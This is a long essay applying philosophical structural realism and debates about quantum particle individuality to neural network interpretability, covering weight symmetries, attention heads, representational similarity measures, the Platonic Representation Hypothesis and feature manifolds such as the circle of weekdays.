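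Neither the quantum count nor the classical count settles whether particles are individuals. French and Rickles explain that the quantum count could be lower because fewer states are open to the particles, which could still be individuals. Quantum theory combines "a left, b right" and "b left, a right" into a single state, either by adding them (bosons) or by subtracting one from the other (fermions), and particles that start in one kind of state never move to the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (2000), Nick Huggett has pointed out that physicists can describe a classical system either by which particles have each property or only by how many do, and that the evidence does not favour either description.

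In 1988 Steven French and Michael Redhead presented the result as a dilemma. Either quantum particles are not individuals, or they are individuals because of something that no experiment could detect, such as a bare "thisness". Ladyman argued in 1998 that realists should believe in structure rather than in objects whose status is so unclear. In *Ontic Structural Realism*, McKenzie (2017) thinks this is too hasty, because many features of things are underdetermined in the same way and we do not usually deny that the things exist. She adds that even Ladyman has since given up the argument, mainly because of work by Simon Saunders.

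### Can relations tell the particles apart?

The identity of indiscernibles, a principle associated with Leibniz, says that no two things share all their properties. On the usual reading of quantum theory, two electrons in a joint state violate this principle because they have all the same properties, including their relations to each other, so their properties are not enough to make them individuals.

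Saunders (2006), in *Are quantum particles objects?*, argues that most particles still count as objects. He uses an idea from Quine, which Max Black's example of two identical spheres, two miles apart in otherwise empty space, illustrates well. Whatever is true of one sphere is true of the other, but each is two miles from a sphere, and nothing is two miles from itself, so there must be two. Such things are called weakly discernible. Two electrons can be weakly discernible too, because they can have opposite spins even though neither has a definite spin of its own, and nothing has a spin opposite to itself. Saunders made an exception for elementary bosons, but Muller and Saunders (2008), in *Discerning fermions*, argue that relations involving probabilities can discern bosons as well.

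Dieks and Versteegh (2007), in *Identical Quantum Particles and Weak Discernibility*, accept the argument for spheres but not for electrons. They compare electrons to euros in a bank account. Suppose a regulation requires the five euros in one account to go to different one-euro accounts. Each euro must then go to a different account from every other euro, but not from itself, yet nobody thinks the account contains five distinct euros rather than a balance of five. Their test is to break the symmetry and see whether the objects can then be named. Adding a third sphere closer to one of Black's two lets us name each by its distance from the third, but identical fermions all have exactly the same relation to any outside reference we add.

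Other critics object that a relation cannot make two things distinct, because it can hold between them only if they are already distinct. Caulton (2013), in *Discerning "indistinguishable" quantum systems*, finds that the proofs by Saunders and his co-authors are technically flawed in that they use quantities that change when the particles are swapped. The theory does not permit such quantities, although Caulton says that permissible substitutes exist. McKenzie reports that most philosophers still think Saunders has shown that particles are individuals.

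The formula for a two-particle state has slots numbered 1 and 2, and philosophers throughout the debate had read these numbers as names for the particles. Caulton later suggested that the numbers are only bookkeeping, and that we should pick particles out by their states, as "the one with spin up" and "the one with spin down". On this approach two electrons always differ in some property, but there can be infinitely many incompatible ways of picking them out. The difference between a numbered slot and what occupies it also matters for networks.

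### Shuffling a hidden layer

Take a network with one hidden layer of n units. For an input x, it computes

f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants that the network adds, and σ is a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Let P be a permutation matrix, which puts the entries of a list in a different order. Because the ReLU treats each entry separately, it makes no difference whether we reorder before or after it, so σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). Now replace W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. The network computes

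W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂ = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = f(x),

since Pᵀ undoes P. There are n! ways to order n units, so if no two units have the same weights, each setting of the weights belongs to a family of n! settings that compute the same function. For only ten hidden units that is 3,628,800.

Rotations don't have this property. A ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the order of the operations matters, no adjustment of W₁ and W₂ can compensate for the rotation. Besides reordering units, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing what the network computes. Reorderings and positive rescalings of single units are the only invertible linear maps that give the same result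 whether applied before or after a ReLU. CKA is unchanged by rotations but changes when a single unit is stretched, so its symmetries differ from the layer's.

A ReLU layer has n special axes, one for each unit, and every change that preserves its function maps this set of axes onto itself. The computation therefore determines which directions are the axes, though not their order. This counts against the idea that the symmetry eliminates the units.

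### A change of labels

Unlike electrons, the units of a trained network usually have individual features we can track, because their weights differ. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes the absolute value of a number as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). One unit responds to positive inputs and the other to negative ones. If we swap them, the unit that responds to positive inputs moves from first place to second, but we can still find it. This property alone distinguishes the two units, so we don't need to appeal to weak discernibility, let alone a hidden thisness. A moderate ontic structural realist could easily accept such units, since a unit's weights are largely its connections to other units.

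Units also lack the unusual statistics that started the argument in physics. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin for each of two units to set its incoming weight to 1 or −1. The two weights differ with probability 1/2, as for classical particles, rather than 1/3, as for bosons, or 1, as for fermions. By Huggett's reasoning, this doesn't show that the units have a hidden identity either, because one could describe the layer by how many units have each weight and give the mixed case twice the probability of each of the other two.

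A better comparison comes from general relativity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the points of spacetime do not differ intrinsically, so if we smoothly shift all the physical properties from some points to others, the pattern stays the same and no observation reveals a difference. Anyone who counts the original and shifted arrangements as different possibilities must accept that the theory does not determine which one occurs. This is the hole argument of John Earman and John Norton, and some philosophers respond by denying that points have any identity of their own. French and Rickles suggest a link between this symmetry and the permutation of particles, since both may indicate that a theory contains more mathematical structure than there is in the world.

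In a hidden layer, the numbered places correspond to the points and the weights correspond to the properties. Swapping the weights at places 3 and 7 leaves the pattern unchanged, so "unit 3" doesn't name anything that two networks could share. But denying identity to bare places doesn't affect anything that the pattern itself distinguishes, and a unit with its own set of weights is part of the pattern. Caulton's advice for electrons works even better here, because we can pick out the units by their weights and treat the numbers as labels.

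The comparison is still loose, because units are interchangeable only with respect to the function the network computes, which is a weaker sense than in physics. French and Rickles report Peter Kosso's point that observing a symmetry requires a fixed standard for checking that the change took place. No such standard exists for a swap of identical particles, since everything observable stays the same. But the file of weights provides one for a network, because anyone who opens it can see that the numbers in row 3 are now in row 7.

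Permuting the units affects feature directions even less. Like a rotation, it changes their coordinates but not their values on any input. In the four-city layer, swapping the units changes the "capital" direction from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6) and the activation for Paris from (7, 1) to (1, 7), and Paris still scores 5. Someone could therefore deny that units are individuals and still believe in a definite list of features. The numbering of that list is arbitrary, though, because an SAE has its own hidden layer, and we can reorder its dictionary as freely as the units of any other layer.

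### Units that are exactly alike

The proper counterpart of two electrons is a pair of units with the same incoming weights w, the same bias b and the same outgoing weights v. Such units have the same activation on every input, and together they contribute

vσ(w·x + b) + vσ(w·x + b) = 2vσ(w·x + b)

to the next layer. A single unit with outgoing weights 2v would do the same work, so we can merge the pair without changing the function.

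We can also keep the similarity geometry, because copying a unit changes the Gram matrix in the same way as multiplying the unit's activations by √2. We therefore multiply the merged unit's incoming weights and bias by √2 and divide its outgoing weights by √2. The network then has one unit fewer but the same function and Gram matrix as before.

The case for individuality is weaker for duplicate units than for electrons, because neither the function nor the geometry fixes how many units there are. McKenzie notes that nobody disputes how many particles there are, only whether they are individuals. Duplicate units resemble the euros that Dieks and Versteegh describe, where there is a total but no fact about which euro is which.

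Weak discernibility doesn't help much either. Units in the same layer of an ordinary network have no connections to each other, so the wiring contains no relation that one duplicate has to the other but not to itself. Frigg and Votsis mention that Hannes Leitgeb and Ladyman used graphs with unlabelled nodes to show that even weak versions of Leibniz's principle can fail. The simplest such graph has two nodes and no edges, much like a pair of duplicate units. Arguing that the units are distinct because deleting either one leaves the other in place takes for granted that there are two.

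The argument from physics works best for exact duplicates, but these are unusual in practice. Plain gradient descent gives identical units identical updates, so a pair that started out identical would stay identical, and researchers start from random weights partly to prevent this.

### Aligning and merging trained networks

The order of the units matters in practice when we average the weights of two networks to combine them. In the absolute-value network, the incoming weights are (1, −1) and the outgoing weights are (1, 1). Swapping the units gives an equivalent network with incoming weights (−1, 1). The average of the two has incoming weights (0, 0) and outputs zero for every input. If we undo the swap before averaging, we get the original network.

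*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) reviews the history of this problem. In 2018 two teams found that paths through the space of weights can connect separately trained networks without a significant loss of performance. Researchers soon turned to straight paths, which matter for merging because the average of two networks lies halfway along the line between them. Entezari and colleagues then conjectured that a straight path without significant loss can probably join two networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, once the units of one are suitably reordered. Git Re-Basin, from 2022, is a well-known method for finding that order. Researchers first aligned simple layered networks and image-recognition networks this way and, more recently, transformers, though vision models seem easier to align than language models.

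If two separately trained networks merge well after reordering, this suggests that training produces similar units each time and only their order varies. That would be evidence for treating units as recurring, identifiable things. The evidence is not conclusive, because *Beyond Structural Symmetries* also cites work from 2026 in which increasingly wide networks tended to merge without any alignment. The proposed explanation is that the two networks use directions that barely interfere, so the merged network behaves increasingly like an ensemble, which pools the answers of separate models. If so, two networks can merge well even when no unit in one matches a unit in the other.

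Permutations can also help connect two networks when units have no special standing. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) examines networks without a ReLU. With two invertible weight matrices, the perfect solutions form two regions that no continuous path of perfect solutions connects. Swapping two hidden units moves a solution from one region to the other because it reverses the sign of a determinant, but any other invertible map with a negative determinant would do the same. So the fact that a permutation improves the connection between two networks does not prove that the units it reorders are natural parts.

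### Attention heads

In some parts of a transformer, units really do lose their status as individuals. An attention head computes how much one word should draw on another by taking the dot product of a query from the first and a key from the second. The weight matrices W_Q and W_K, which produce the queries and keys, affect the result only through the product W_QW_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W_Q with W_QA and W_K with W_K(A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes the same freedom for the values, the vectors that carry the information a head passes on, and notes that whole heads can also swap places.

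This is a much better argument against treating units as individuals than permutation is. The matrix A can mix all the coordinates of a query, so another network can compute the same function without having any coordinate that plays the role of, say, the third one. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) ranks the symmetries of a transformer's parts by generality, from permutations to arbitrary invertible maps, and places attention at the most general end.

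The case for treating attention heads as individuals is stronger than the case for treating their coordinates that way. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves a theorem about when two sets of heads compute the same function and interprets it as showing that attention heads are linearly independent. Roughly, one head's contribution cannot be reproduced by combining those of the others. A structuralist could therefore regard a head as an identifiable part while denying that its coordinates are.

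Many recent models allow less freedom. Rotary position embeddings encode a word's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys, and only maps that commute with these rotations remain symmetries. One can still rotate and rescale each pair, but not mix different pairs. Grouped-query attention makes several heads share the same keys, so these heads must change together. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) works out the effect for Llama-2-70B, which has 64 heads of dimension 128 in 8 groups. With neither feature, the query and key weights in one layer could vary in 64 × 128² = 1,048,576 independent ways without affecting the function. Grouping alone reduces this to 131,072, and by the paper's formula both features together leave 8 × 128 = 1,024. The coordinates' degree of individuality thus depends on design choices that engineers can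 make for other reasons.

Even rescaling can change which parts of a network seem important. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying a head's query weights by a positive number and dividing its key weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged but scales the two sets of gradients in opposite directions. Ranking heads by gradient size can therefore give different results for networks that compute the same function. The same problem affects single units in the SwiGLU layers of Llama-style models, whose weights can be rescaled in a similar way.

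### Does the residual stream have special axes?

The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. No ReLU acts on it directly, so nothing so far singles out its coordinates. Before a layer reads the stream, many models apply RMSNorm, which divides the list by the root of its average squared entry. A rotation preserves length, so we can rotate before or after this step and get the same result. *ARO* (2026) restates the consequence that we can rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights that read from and write to it, and get the same function. On this description the stream has no privileged axes, and single coordinates mean nothing apart from the directions that the layers use.

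Most versions of RMSNorm also multiply each coordinate by a learned number, its gain, which seems to make the choice of axes matter again. With gains of 1 and 3, the list (1, 1) becomes (1, 3). If we first rotate the list by 45 degrees, it becomes (0, √2), the same gains turn it into (0, 3√2), and rotating back gives (3, 3) instead of (1, 3). *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that when all coordinates share a single gain, rotating before RMSNorm gives the same result as rotating after it. With separate gains, we can't rotate the coordinates freely, but *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that we can still reorder them as long as their gains move with them.

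The difference is partly notational. Multiplying a coordinate by 3 and then by a weight is the same as multiplying it once by three times the weight, so we can move the gains into the next layer's weights and leave a plain RMSNorm. The rewritten network computes the same function and is again symmetric under every rotation. The gains therefore do not make the axes special in the way a ReLU does, since a ReLU cannot be moved into the weights. *GaugeQuant* (2026) encounters a corresponding limit in the layers between attention blocks, where the weights cannot fully absorb a rotation of the hidden units.

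Training could still distinguish the axes from other directions, since common optimisers treat each coordinate separately. *GaugeQuant* offers some indirect evidence that coordinates matter in practice. It learns rotations that suppress outliers, the unusually large values that make it hard to store a model at lower precision. These rotations would achieve little if the large values were already spread evenly over the coordinates. An axis with such outliers is special because of the statistics of the activations or the history of training. Rotating it away does not change the network's function, so the axis belongs to the network's structure only if structure includes more than what the network computes.

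## Which relations count as the structure?

Whether an axis with outliers belongs to a network's structure depends on which relations make up that structure. Two layers can differ in their distances but have the same neighbours, or the same effect on the output. Anyone who holds that structure is all we can know of a representation, or all there is to it, therefore has to choose which relations count.

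A structural realist has to choose which relations count, because it isn't enough to claim that a network has some structure of a certain form. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Russell that any collection with the right number of members has every formal structure. For example, we can arrange any four activations in a ring by listing four pairs that form a ring and calling the list a relation. Claiming that some relation among the activations forms a ring therefore amounts only to claiming that there are four of them. To claim more, a structural realist must specify the relation and give a reason for preferring it to all the others.

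### Four candidates

Four kinds of relation have a serious claim to be the structure of a layer:

| Candidate | Relation between two activations | Changes that make no difference | Two layers count as the same when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Their distance | Shifts, rotations and reflections, and usually uniform rescaling | All distances match, perhaps up to a common factor |
| Kernel | A similarity score, such as their dot product | For dot products, rotations and reflections about the origin | All scores match |
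| Topological | Whether they are neighbours, or connected through neighbours | Stretching and bending that keep neighbours, clusters or holes intact | Neighbours, clusters or holes match |
| Causal | How differently the later layers respond to them | Any change that the later layers undo, and any difference they do not read | Corresponding pairs of states differ equally in their effects |

The metric and kernel candidates are closely related, since centred dot products and distances determine each other. Uncentred dot products also preserve the position of the origin. Other kernels weight distances differently. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), is near 1 for pairs much closer than σ and near 0 for pairs much further apart. Its values still determine every distance exactly, but when σ is small, a score such as CKA computed from them responds mainly to pairs that are close together.

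Two shapes are topologically the same if one can be stretched and bent into the other without tearing or gluing. By that standard, any two sets of n separate points are the same, so the topological candidate faces nearly the same problem that Newman raised. Researchers therefore use distances to build a graph, linking each point to its k nearest neighbours or to every point within some threshold, and then compare graphs. They can also raise the threshold gradually and record when separate groups merge and when loops appear and fill in, a method called persistent homology. Neighbours and holes are different relations, since stretching a ring into a long oval preserves the hole but can change which points are nearest to each other.

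Differential geometry has a standard construction for the causal candidate, called pulling a distance back. Let g be the function that the later layers compute from an activation x, and let J be its derivative at x. A small change δ in the activation changes the output by about Jδ, so we define the length of δ as ‖Jδ‖ instead of ‖δ‖. For states further apart, we add up these lengths along the shortest path between them. The lengths stay the same if we replace every activation x by Ax and have the next layer apply A⁻¹ first. The change becomes Aδ and the derivative becomes JA⁻¹, so the length is ‖JA⁻¹Aδ‖ = ‖Jδ‖.

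In the earlier toy layer, the cat was at (2, 0), the dog at (1, 1) and the car at (−3, −1). If the later layers add the two units, the outputs are 2, 2 and −4. The causal distance between the cat and the dog is then 0, although their activations are 1.41 apart, and the car is at a causal distance of 6 from both. Tripling the second unit and dividing its outgoing weight by three leaves the outputs and causal distances unchanged.

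Comparing the outputs for each pair of inputs would be simpler, but it would give every layer of a network the same table, because all the layers lead to the same outputs. The pulled-back distance also covers states that no input produces, so it includes what would happen if somebody changed the activation. Using it still requires choosing a distance between outputs. For a language model, a natural choice is some measure of the difference between two probability distributions over the next word.

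Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange many of the metric and topological relations by how much they determine. Exact distances determine the order of all distances. That order determines how the other inputs rank by distance from any given input, and the rankings determine each input's k nearest neighbours. Two networks can therefore agree on a weak relation and disagree on a stronger one. The order of all distances also determines the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Neither the tree nor the neighbour sets determine the other.

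### Which layer is more similar?

Suppose that three invented layers have one unit each and produce these activations for four inputs:

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Horse | Car | Nearest neighbours shared with A | Tree links shared with A | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 9 | 15 | | | |
| B | 0 | 4 | 9 | 99 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 11 | 15 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.97 |

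B is more similar to A than C is by nearest neighbours, but C is more similar by CKA, which for one-unit layers is the squared correlation between the two lists. In B, every input keeps its nearest neighbour, but the car is much further away, which lowers CKA. In C, the dog and the horse get new nearest neighbours, although the overall arrangement has hardly changed. The spanning tree does not distinguish B from C, because it is the chain from cat to dog to horse to car in all three layers.

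With RSA, whether B or C is the closer match depends on how one compares the tables of distances. Ordinary correlation gives 0.66 for B and 0.91 for C, but rank correlation gives 0.94 for B and 0.71 for C. On the causal candidate, the three layers may not differ at all. If the next layer only checks whether the activation exceeds 12, all three give the same four answers.

Real networks raise the same problem. Gröger and colleagues cite several evaluations which found that similarity measures with different invariances can lead to qualitatively different conclusions. They also cite work by Soni and colleagues in which the choice of measure changed which networks seemed to match the brain best.

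### What happens when we discard distances?

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, tested how much of the distance table researchers need. They apply two thresholds, l and u, to every distance d:

- d becomes 0 if d ≤ l;
- d becomes (d − l)/(u − l) if l < d < u;
- d becomes 1 if d ≥ u.

If l is zero and u is the largest distance, only the overall scale is lost. As l and u get closer together, the table approaches a yes-or-no record of which pairs are neighbours. Varying the two thresholds therefore gives a family of measures ranging from geometric to topological. Lin and Kriegeskorte also use the transformed distances to build a graph that links only pairs closer than u. They call the length of the shortest path between two points in this graph a geodesic distance.

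They discard very small distances because noise makes them unreliable. They discard large ones because once a later stage can perfectly tell two inputs apart, moving them further apart does not help it. They compare a representation to a storage room, where related things have to be together but unrelated things can be apart in many ways. A point can move towards a given place in only one direction but away from it in many, especially in a high-dimensional space. Differences among large distances may therefore be accidents of one brain or one training run.

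In an artificial example of what the family can detect, 40 points lie along a figure eight, which has two holes because the line crosses itself. In a second version, the lines just miss each other, leaving one hole. Each version has a flat form and a form bent out of the plane. Ordinary distances group the two flat shapes together and the two bent shapes together. Geodesic distances group the shapes mainly by whether the line crosses itself, because the crossing provides a shortcut between many pairs of points.

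The first real test used brain scans from 24 people who viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places. For each person, Lin and Kriegeskorte tried to identify eight visual regions by matching each region's table to the average tables of the other 23 people. The best setting had l at the 40th percentile of distances and u at the 65th, so it kept differences only within that middle quarter. Its advantage was not significant, and the topological and geometric ends of the family did about equally well (p = 0.43). Measures that recorded only very close neighbours did worse.

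Lin and Kriegeskorte repeated the test on ten copies of a nine-layer image-recognition network, each trained from a different random start, by trying to identify each layer from the other copies. With little noise, the topological and geometric measures again performed about equally well. With more noise added to the distances, the geometric measures did better. This is some evidence against the idea that discarding distances protects against noise, although they describe topology-sensitive measures as robust to it. They conclude that topology should not generally replace geometry.

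Researchers gained a simpler description and a way to test hypotheses about shape alone. A theory might predict that a brain region represents the angles of lines on a ring, without predicting any distances. But topology does not capture uneven spacing. If the region represents vertical and horizontal lines more precisely than slanted ones, the representation is still topologically a ring.

Lin and Kriegeskorte replaced each distance by its rank before applying the thresholds, so even their most geometric measure kept only the order of the distances. Their tests suggest that one can discard much of that order and still recognise a layer or a region, but they do not show whether the sizes of the distances would have helped.

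### Do networks converge on distances or on neighbours?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that more capable networks converge on a shared model of reality, even when they differ in training objective, data and modality, such as images and text. To test it, they gave 1,024 images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then counted how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours a vision model and a language model shared. The overlap increased with the models' capability.

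A structural realist may take this as evidence of which relations are real. Shi and colleagues point out that the hypothesis, taken literally, implies agreement on all distances, because the idealised learners that Huh and colleagues describe would agree on them. The evidence, however, concerns only which points are neighbours, which is a much weaker relation.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the study with the same inputs and 204 pairs of models, using the correction for chance described earlier. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Two other global measures also lost their trend.

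The correlation stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap, where chance agreement on 1,024 inputs is about 1% regardless of model width. It also stayed high for a version of CKA restricted to shared neighbours. CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which tests whether close pairs are equally close, showed no agreement after correction. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours.

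*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper uses a global measure that ignores distances, the share of spanning-tree links that two models have in common. On the same 204 pairs, this share increased with model size after correction, much as neighbour overlap did.

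They then gave each shared neighbour or tree link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. At a moderately strict setting, where a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to about 0.39, only 39% of the local agreement and 35% of the global agreement remained. Some reduction was inevitable, since the weights can only lower the score. It is more telling that the increase in agreement with model size also flattened as the requirement became stricter. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on relations at both scales, and much less on distances.

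The evidence for global convergence is weaker than this suggests. Shi and colleagues prove that, when no two distances are equal, a spanning tree contains the link from every input to its nearest neighbour. In their data, these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so the tree again mostly measures local agreement. The remaining links agreed more often than chance in at least 93% of model pairs, but they did not establish a trend with model size.

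Shi and colleagues also question the case against CKA. Gröger and colleagues took the best score among all pairs of layers before correcting it, so they corrected mainly for the layers with the highest chance level. In model families where that level grows as fast as the score, the correction can remove or reverse a trend. For the LLaMA-1 models, it changed the rank correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, the trend in CKA kept its direction after correction in all four families. Two of the families have only three sizes each, so their trends are weak evidence either way. Convergence on global geometry therefore remains an open question.

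Even the trend in neighbour overlap can depend on how the activations are prepared. In one model family, the correlation between overlap at the middle layers and model size was 0.84 with the original preparation, but −0.92 when Shi and colleagues only scaled each activation to unit length.

The number of inputs also affects the result. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) compared models on much larger collections, including one with a million image-caption pairs, and found that neighbour overlap fell sharply unless the number of neighbours also grew. In the larger collections, an input's nearest neighbour was closer in each model, but it was no longer the same in both. Shi and colleagues think the overlap fell at least partly because ten neighbours out of a million are much closer together than ten out of a thousand, which makes the test finer.

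In their own data, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 9.1% with 256 inputs to 0.85% with 16,384. Chance overlap fell faster, so the measured overlap rose from about 2.3 to about 14 times chance. Increasing the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of inputs kept the overlap nearly stable. The models thus agree much better on rough neighbourhoods than on exact neighbours, though their agreement on exact neighbours is still far above chance.

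Vision and language models do not order all distances the same way, so their differences can't be explained only by one model stretching large distances more. Shi and colleagues tested that explanation by fitting an increasing curve from one model's squared distances to the other's. The curve explained a median of at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than a straight line did.

None of this would settle what the shared relations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML (2026)* objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence, since models could also agree because of spurious correlations. It suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may require analysing how networks use representations in tasks.

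### Symmetry, stability and behaviour

A structural realist could choose among the candidates by which relations survive the computation's own symmetries, which recur across networks, or which explain behaviour.

Symmetry is a reason not to count distances as part of the structure. The symmetries of a linear readout and of a ReLU layer both include stretching one unit more than another, which changes distances and dot products. It can also change nearest neighbours, as when tripling the second unit in the toy layer moved the car's nearest neighbour from the dog to the cat. These symmetries do preserve holes, because a stretched ring is still a ring. They also preserve pulled-back distances, because the change in the weights cancels the change in the activations.

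Training may not fix the distances that a network's function leaves open, so a defender of distances cannot assume that it does. Shi and colleagues analysed a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it using only weighted sums. Each solution has a family of stretched versions that give the same output. Under idealised gradient descent, the random starting weights determine which version a run reaches, and more data does not make two runs agree.

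In their experiment with ordinary training, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size met the standard for distances, CKA or neighbours. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, runs agreed reliably on all three from 4,096 examples upwards. Distances can therefore be reproducible across networks trained in a certain way, even if the function alone does not determine them. Whether they belong to the structure depends on whether the structure includes the effects of training.

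Stability is the criterion with the best-established basis in philosophy, because structural realists in the philosophy of science look for what survives changes of theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Both the phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's oxygen theory classified burning, breathing and the calcination of metals as the same kind of process, and smelting as the reverse. Chemists kept this classification when they abandoned phlogiston. In vision and language models, neighbour relations are the closest counterpart to such a classification, because models with quite different inputs share them.

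Stability is too easy to achieve with weak relations, though. All networks that give different inputs different activations preserve the distinctness of those inputs, but this is too trivial to count as a discovery about structure. The criterion should favour the most informative relation that recurs more often than chance. Which relation that is depends on the networks we compare. Networks that differ only in their random initialization may share much of their geometry, while a vision model and a language model mainly share which inputs are near each other.

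Neighbours are not always stable either. Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, two common training objectives lead to the same order of distances but different geometry. When they trained real image networks with the two objectives, even the neighbours differed in all 64 pairs of networks.

Behavioural evidence supports the causal candidate most clearly. Davari and colleagues reduced CKA to almost zero while a classifier kept working, which is a problem for anyone who wants distances to explain what a network does. Lin and Kriegeskorte's reason for ignoring large distances is also partly causal, since it concerns what a later stage can tell apart.

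The causal candidate defines closeness by effects on the output, so it is hardly surprising that closeness predicts the output. The explanation has content only when it covers cases that did not go into the definition, such as what happens after an intervention or what an earlier layer contributes. The causal candidate also ignores anything the later layers do not use, including information that a researcher could easily read from the activations.

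The best choice of relations therefore depends on the form of structural realism. An epistemic structural realist who wants to know what networks with different designs have in common has most reason to choose neighbour relations at a stated scale, because the evidence that networks share them is strongest. An ontic structural realist needs relations that could make up the representation itself. Distances are a poor candidate when a change of units can alter them without affecting the computation. Causal relations are a better candidate, and they fit the modal emphasis of French and Ladyman's view. But the studies of convergence compared activations and not their downstream effects, so they leave open whether networks also share causal relations.

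## Do feature manifolds replace single directions?

Structural realists would expect some concepts to depend on how several activations are arranged, so that no single direction could represent them. The best-studied example is the days of the week, which language models represent roughly on a circle in calendar order. Researchers call such curved, low-dimensional sets of activations feature manifolds, and some now want manifolds to replace directions as the basic units of interpretability.

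### The circle of days

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the circles using SAEs. They reasoned that an SAE cannot rebuild a circle from one direction, and that the sparsity penalty discourages using two directions at once. The SAE should therefore learn many directions in the circle's plane, at small angles to one another. They grouped similar dictionary directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. They found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, a small language model, and for days and months in Mistral 7B.

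An idealised circle shows why one direction isn't enough. Place day k at the angle 2πk/7, with Monday as day 0:

| Day | First direction, cos(2πk/7) | Second direction, sin(2πk/7) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

On the first direction, Tuesday and Sunday have the same score. Other directions do no better. On a direction at angle φ, day k scores cos(2πk/7 − φ), and moving on to the next day changes the score by

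−2 sin(π/7) sin(2πk/7 + π/7 − φ).

Over a week, the last sine takes its values at seven equally spaced angles, and at most four of those values can have the same sign. The score therefore rises on at most four of the seven steps, so it cannot order the days from Monday to Sunday, which would require six rises in a row.

A single direction isn't enough to count forward either. Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62 on the first direction, but the days after them, Wednesday and Monday, score −0.22 and 1. Finding the next day's score requires the current day's scores on both directions.

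A single direction can still pick out a single day. On Monday's direction, Monday scores 1 and no other day scores above 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 separates it from the other days. Seven such directions would identify all the days, but no single one would represent their order.

### When does a feature need two dimensions?

Two coordinates may describe two separate features instead of one two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts (their example is latitude and longitude) or shows that it is a mixture. In a mixture, one part is zero on some of the inputs, as when each dog breed has its own direction. A feature that doesn't split in either way is irreducible.

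The two coordinates of the days of the week are not independent, since if the first is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78. The days are also far from a mixture. A straight line passes through at most two of the seven points, so at most two days can have the same projection onto any direction. By contrast, if seven dog breeds each had their own direction, the projection onto each direction would be zero for six of the breeds.

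Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to splitting. Out of 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th by a combined score. The researchers say they don't know why they found so few other interpretable cases. They also acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and doesn't depend on what the model uses. GPT-2 has the circle of days but correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Which day is two days from Monday?", while Mistral 7B answered 31. In Mistral, changing the position on the circle changed the answer.

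They also point out that the circles are still linear in one sense, because each lies in a flat subspace of a few dimensions. The circles are therefore consistent with the idea that an activation is a sum of parts from different subspaces.

### Activations as sums of manifolds

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* Most of them work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that develops tools for finding manifolds and so has a stake in the conclusion that directions are not enough.

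In their model, called an additive mixture of manifolds, an activation is

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …,

where each m is a point on one manifold, each f places that manifold in activation space, and only a few of the many manifolds contribute to any one input. The activation for a sentence about a hot Wednesday might be a point on the circle of days plus a point on a curve for temperature. If every manifold is a ray, i.e. a half-line from the origin, each term is a fixed direction times an amount, and the model becomes the linear representation hypothesis again. Single directions are therefore a special case. Bhalla and colleagues say that they adopt the model to make the problem precise and do not claim that networks satisfy it.

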